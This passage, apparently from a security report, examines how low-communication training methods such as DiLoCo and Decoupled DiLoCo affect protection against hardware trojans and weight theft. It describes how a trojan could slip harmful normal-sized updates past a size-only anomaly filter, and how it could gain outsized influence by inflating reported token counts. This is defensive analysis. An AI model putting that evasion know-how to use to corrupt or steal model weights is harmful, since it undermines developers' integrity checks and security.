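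Mixing suppliers between clusters does not protect a model from corruption during training. A trojan in the training cluster's chips can alter the weights, and every other cluster then runs the altered model correctly. A trojan that alters answers after training does less damage because it affects only the users whose requests reach the compromised chips.

The mixed fleet helps against corruption mainly by reducing the work of spot checks, because a developer that trains on both kinds of chip has already written, for other reasons, most of the second version of the training software that the checks need.

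### Training that synchronizes rarely

Clusters from different suppliers can also contribute to one model if they exchange results only occasionally. The best-known method is Google's DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each group of accelerators holds a complete copy of the model and trains it separately on its own examples. After *H* steps, the groups compare how far their weights have moved, average the movements, and start again from a common set of weights:

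θ_new = θ_old − η · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

Here θ_old is the shared set of weights at the start of the round, *M* is the number of groups, Δₘ is θ_old minus the weights that group *m* reached, and *η* sets the size of the shared step. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, group A moves it to 0.90 and group B moves it to 0.94. The movements are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. If *η* is 0.7, the new shared weight is 1.00 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.944. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries part of the earlier shared steps forward. This works much better than simply averaging the groups' weights.

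This removes many of the obstacles to a joint run on two makers' accelerators. Each maker's own library handles the collective operations inside its group. The groups exchange data so seldom that it can go through host memory and over ordinary network connections. Rounding differences also can't make the groups' copies of the model drift far apart, because each group regularly replaces its weights with the shared ones.

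The first experiments were small. The original DiLoCo trained models of 60 million to 400 million weights on at most eight Nvidia A100s, according to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026). A later system, Photon, trained models of up to 7 billion weights at up to five sites on different continents, with no more than two H100s at each.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

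In the original method, all the groups exchange results at the same moment, so one slow or broken group holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to wait for every group. Each group sends its results to a central synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors. The synchronizer can continue with results from a single group, but waits briefly for more if it has time to spare.

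The synchronizer divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges each one every 24 steps, so one fragment is due at every step. For a model of 12 billion weights at two bytes each, a fragment is one gigabyte, which takes two seconds to send at 4 gigabits per second. Sending the whole model at once would take 48 seconds. The groups continue training during the exchange.

The researchers trained a model of 5 billion weights on one trillion tokens, using eight groups. They compared this setup with ordinary data parallelism that can keep running without broken machines. In one pair of runs, they simulated the failures of a cluster with 1.2 million chips, each breaking down once a year on average.

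| Measure | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Average text score, no failures | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| Average image score, no failures | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average text score, simulated failures | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Average image score, simulated failures | 59.4 | 58.6 |
| Share of cluster time spent on useful work, simulated failures | 58% | 88% |

The differences in quality are small and go in both directions. Similar comparisons with models of up to 9 billion weights also found no clear loss of quality. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, describes a larger run in which a model of 12 billion weights trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization.

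These results suggest that training might survive a stop payload, because it continued after entire groups failed and the groups rejoined when they recovered. If half the groups used one supplier's chips and those chips stopped, the other half could in principle continue without a restart, at about half the speed. But the simulated failures were random, and a trojan could stop every group with the same kind of chip at once.

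Douillard and colleagues also tested a mix of chips, with four groups on one generation of TPU and four on another. The slowest groups were 18 percent slower than the fastest, and they added a further 10 percent of variation.

| How the synchronizer waits | Useful work | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| For all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| For one group only | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
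| For one group, then briefly for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The brief wait recovered nearly all the quality without leaving chips idle. But the model had only 2 billion weights, and Google designed both generations of chip and their software. Like the tests on old and new Nvidia GPUs, this one shows that the method works on chips of different speeds, but it doesn't test different makers' arithmetic or software.

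### Nine clusters and 10,112 chips

In the largest of these experiments, Li and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained a model of 100 billion weights on 2.3 trillion tokens over 33 days, using up to nine clusters. The run peaked at 10,112 accelerators, about four times as many as the largest H2 run but less than a seventh of OpenAI's 75,000.

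The paper doesn't name the accelerators or their makers. Its peak speed figures work out to about 220 trillion calculations per second per chip in the slowest cluster and 510 trillion in the fastest, so the chips were not all alike. Whether they came from more than one designer or foundry is unknown.

Each cluster exchanged weights with a group of 16 ordinary servers about every two hours. A typical cluster of 1,024 chips spent 195 seconds sending its weights, 110 seconds waiting for the update and 135 seconds receiving the result. The total was a little over seven minutes, or about 6 percent of the two hours.

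The clusters trained at different speeds without waiting for each other, which can make learning unstable. A simple version of this approach failed in a test with a small model when the clusters' speeds differed. Li and colleagues stabilized training by rejecting abnormal updates and giving more weight to clusters that had processed more text.

It is unclear how much the method reduces quality at full scale, because nobody trained the same 100-billion-weight model in the ordinary way for comparison. With a 14-billion-weight model and 16 simulated clusters, the method scored lower than data parallelism on two benchmarks (76.1 against 77.1, and 68.2 against 70.3) and higher on a third (72.6 against 69.4). In tests with a model of about one billion weights, results were similar whether the clusters exchanged every 64 or 128 steps, but learning slowed when they worked alone for longer.

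The clusters had 41 hardware and software failures during the 33 days, 31 of them in one newly built cluster. A failure in one cluster didn't stop the others. Each cluster sends a regular signal to the central software, which removes any cluster that misses three in a row, so it would also remove a cluster halted by a stop payload.

Separate clusters can also be cheaper to build. Li and colleagues estimate that connecting 10,000 accelerators in one fast network takes about 400 switches, while splitting them into ten networks of 1,000 takes 240 in total. An operator might therefore have a reason to divide its chips among clusters even apart from security.

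### Leaks and corruption when clusters share a model

Rare synchronization makes leaks easier because every group holds the whole model, and it also requires sending the weights out of the building. At two bytes per weight, a 100-billion-weight model takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending it every two hours averages about 220 megabits per second, far more than a strict limit on outgoing traffic would allow. The operator can encrypt these transfers and restrict them to known destinations, but the gateway must then reliably distinguish them from theft.

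Corruption still spreads through the averaged weights. But all updates pass through a few ordinary servers, so the operator can check for tampering there. The processors in those servers could come from a different foundry than the accelerators. The servers would need their own protection, because they hold the full model and can change it.

The filter in *Di-PS* shows what such a check might catch. It calculates

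E = (G − μ) / σ

where *G* is the size of a cluster's update, *μ* is the recent average size and *σ* is the typical variation. The software discards the update if *E* is more than three times the highest recent score. Suppose updates usually have a size of 10, with a variation of 1, and the highest recent score is 2. The limit is then 6, so the filter discards any update larger than 16. An update of 15 would pass, although it is half as large again as usual.

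Li and colleagues designed this filter to keep training stable, not to stop an attacker. It measures only the size of an update, so a trojan could push the weights in a harmful direction with normal-sized updates. Repeating some of the group's training steps on another supplier's chips would be a stronger check.

An attacker could also exploit the way Decoupled DiLoCo weights its groups. A group's influence depends on the number of tokens it reports multiplied by the number of tokens per step, so doubling the reported tokens without changing the steps would quadruple its influence. An accelerator trojan might be unable to do this if software on the server's main processor keeps the count, but the synchronizer shouldn't accept the figures without checking them.

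### The cost of running several platforms

A fleet avoids most of the engineering needed to make unlike chips work together, but developers still have to make each model work properly on every platform. Anthropic had trouble with this in August and September 2025, when users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. The company traced the complaints to three infrastructure bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the complaints at first looked like normal variation, and includes outside comments on the difficulty of serving a model on three hardware platforms.

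Willison (2025) collected the durations of the bugs from Anthropic's status page. Bugs affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Another bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, with a larger effect in the last week. A separate bug affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from August 26 to September 5.

These notices don't identify the hardware, and a developer with one platform can have serving bugs too, so the whole episode shouldn't be blamed on diversity. The month-long fault shows how long a problem can last when it affects only a small share of requests. In a diverse fleet, a bug in one platform's software or a trojan in one supplier's chips would produce that pattern. Engineers could find either one sooner by recording which platform produced each answer.

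Each platform also needs its own kernels, compiler settings, firmware updates and specialists. Semafor reports that Anthropic hired engineers who can reverse engineer Nvidia's GPUs to reach the instructions that control the chip directly and that Nvidia tries to obscure. Anthropic also built software that assigns each workload to a suitable chip and cloud, and its prospectus says this took years of significant investment.

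The largest developers can afford such costs. If an additional platform needed 100 engineers at $1 million a year each, it would cost $100 million a year. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, so this would be less than half a percent of its annual compute spending at that rate. For a developer that spends $200 million a year on compute, the same team would cost half as much as its compute.

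Adding security staff is harder than adding money. Every platform comes with drivers, management software and often a cloud company whose employees can reach the machines, and each of these gives attackers another way in. This adds to Schneier's case for learning one platform thoroughly.

### The risk of depending on one supplier

If a developer uses only one platform, the supplier can cause it serious harm even without a trojan. A firmware fault could affect every cluster, and a shortage could delay the next model. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it in AI and could put their own need for compute first. They might also learn enough about Anthropic's operations to inform their own strategies. A developer that can move work elsewhere is partly protected against these risks and is in a better position to negotiate prices.

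Long contracts reduce that freedom. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's technology over ten years, and Forlini reports that some of Anthropic's compute deals last up to 20 years. If one supplier turned out to be compromised, Anthropic would still owe those payments, even with other platforms available.

Anthropic is also starting to lease data centers run by other partners, to depend less on the three cloud companies. Its largest infrastructure partner in 2026 is Broadcom, with $42 billion in potential financing. Broadcom helps design Google's TPUs and sells network chips, so moving away from the cloud companies could make Anthropic's fleet more dependent on one chip designer.

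Developers can keep the commercial benefits of using several suppliers without giving every supplier access to every model. They could train and test an unreleased model on their best-protected platform, use the others for released models, and keep a tested version of the training software ready on a second platform. This would restrict how they could use some chips, but it would limit the number of suppliers that could leak the most valuable weights.
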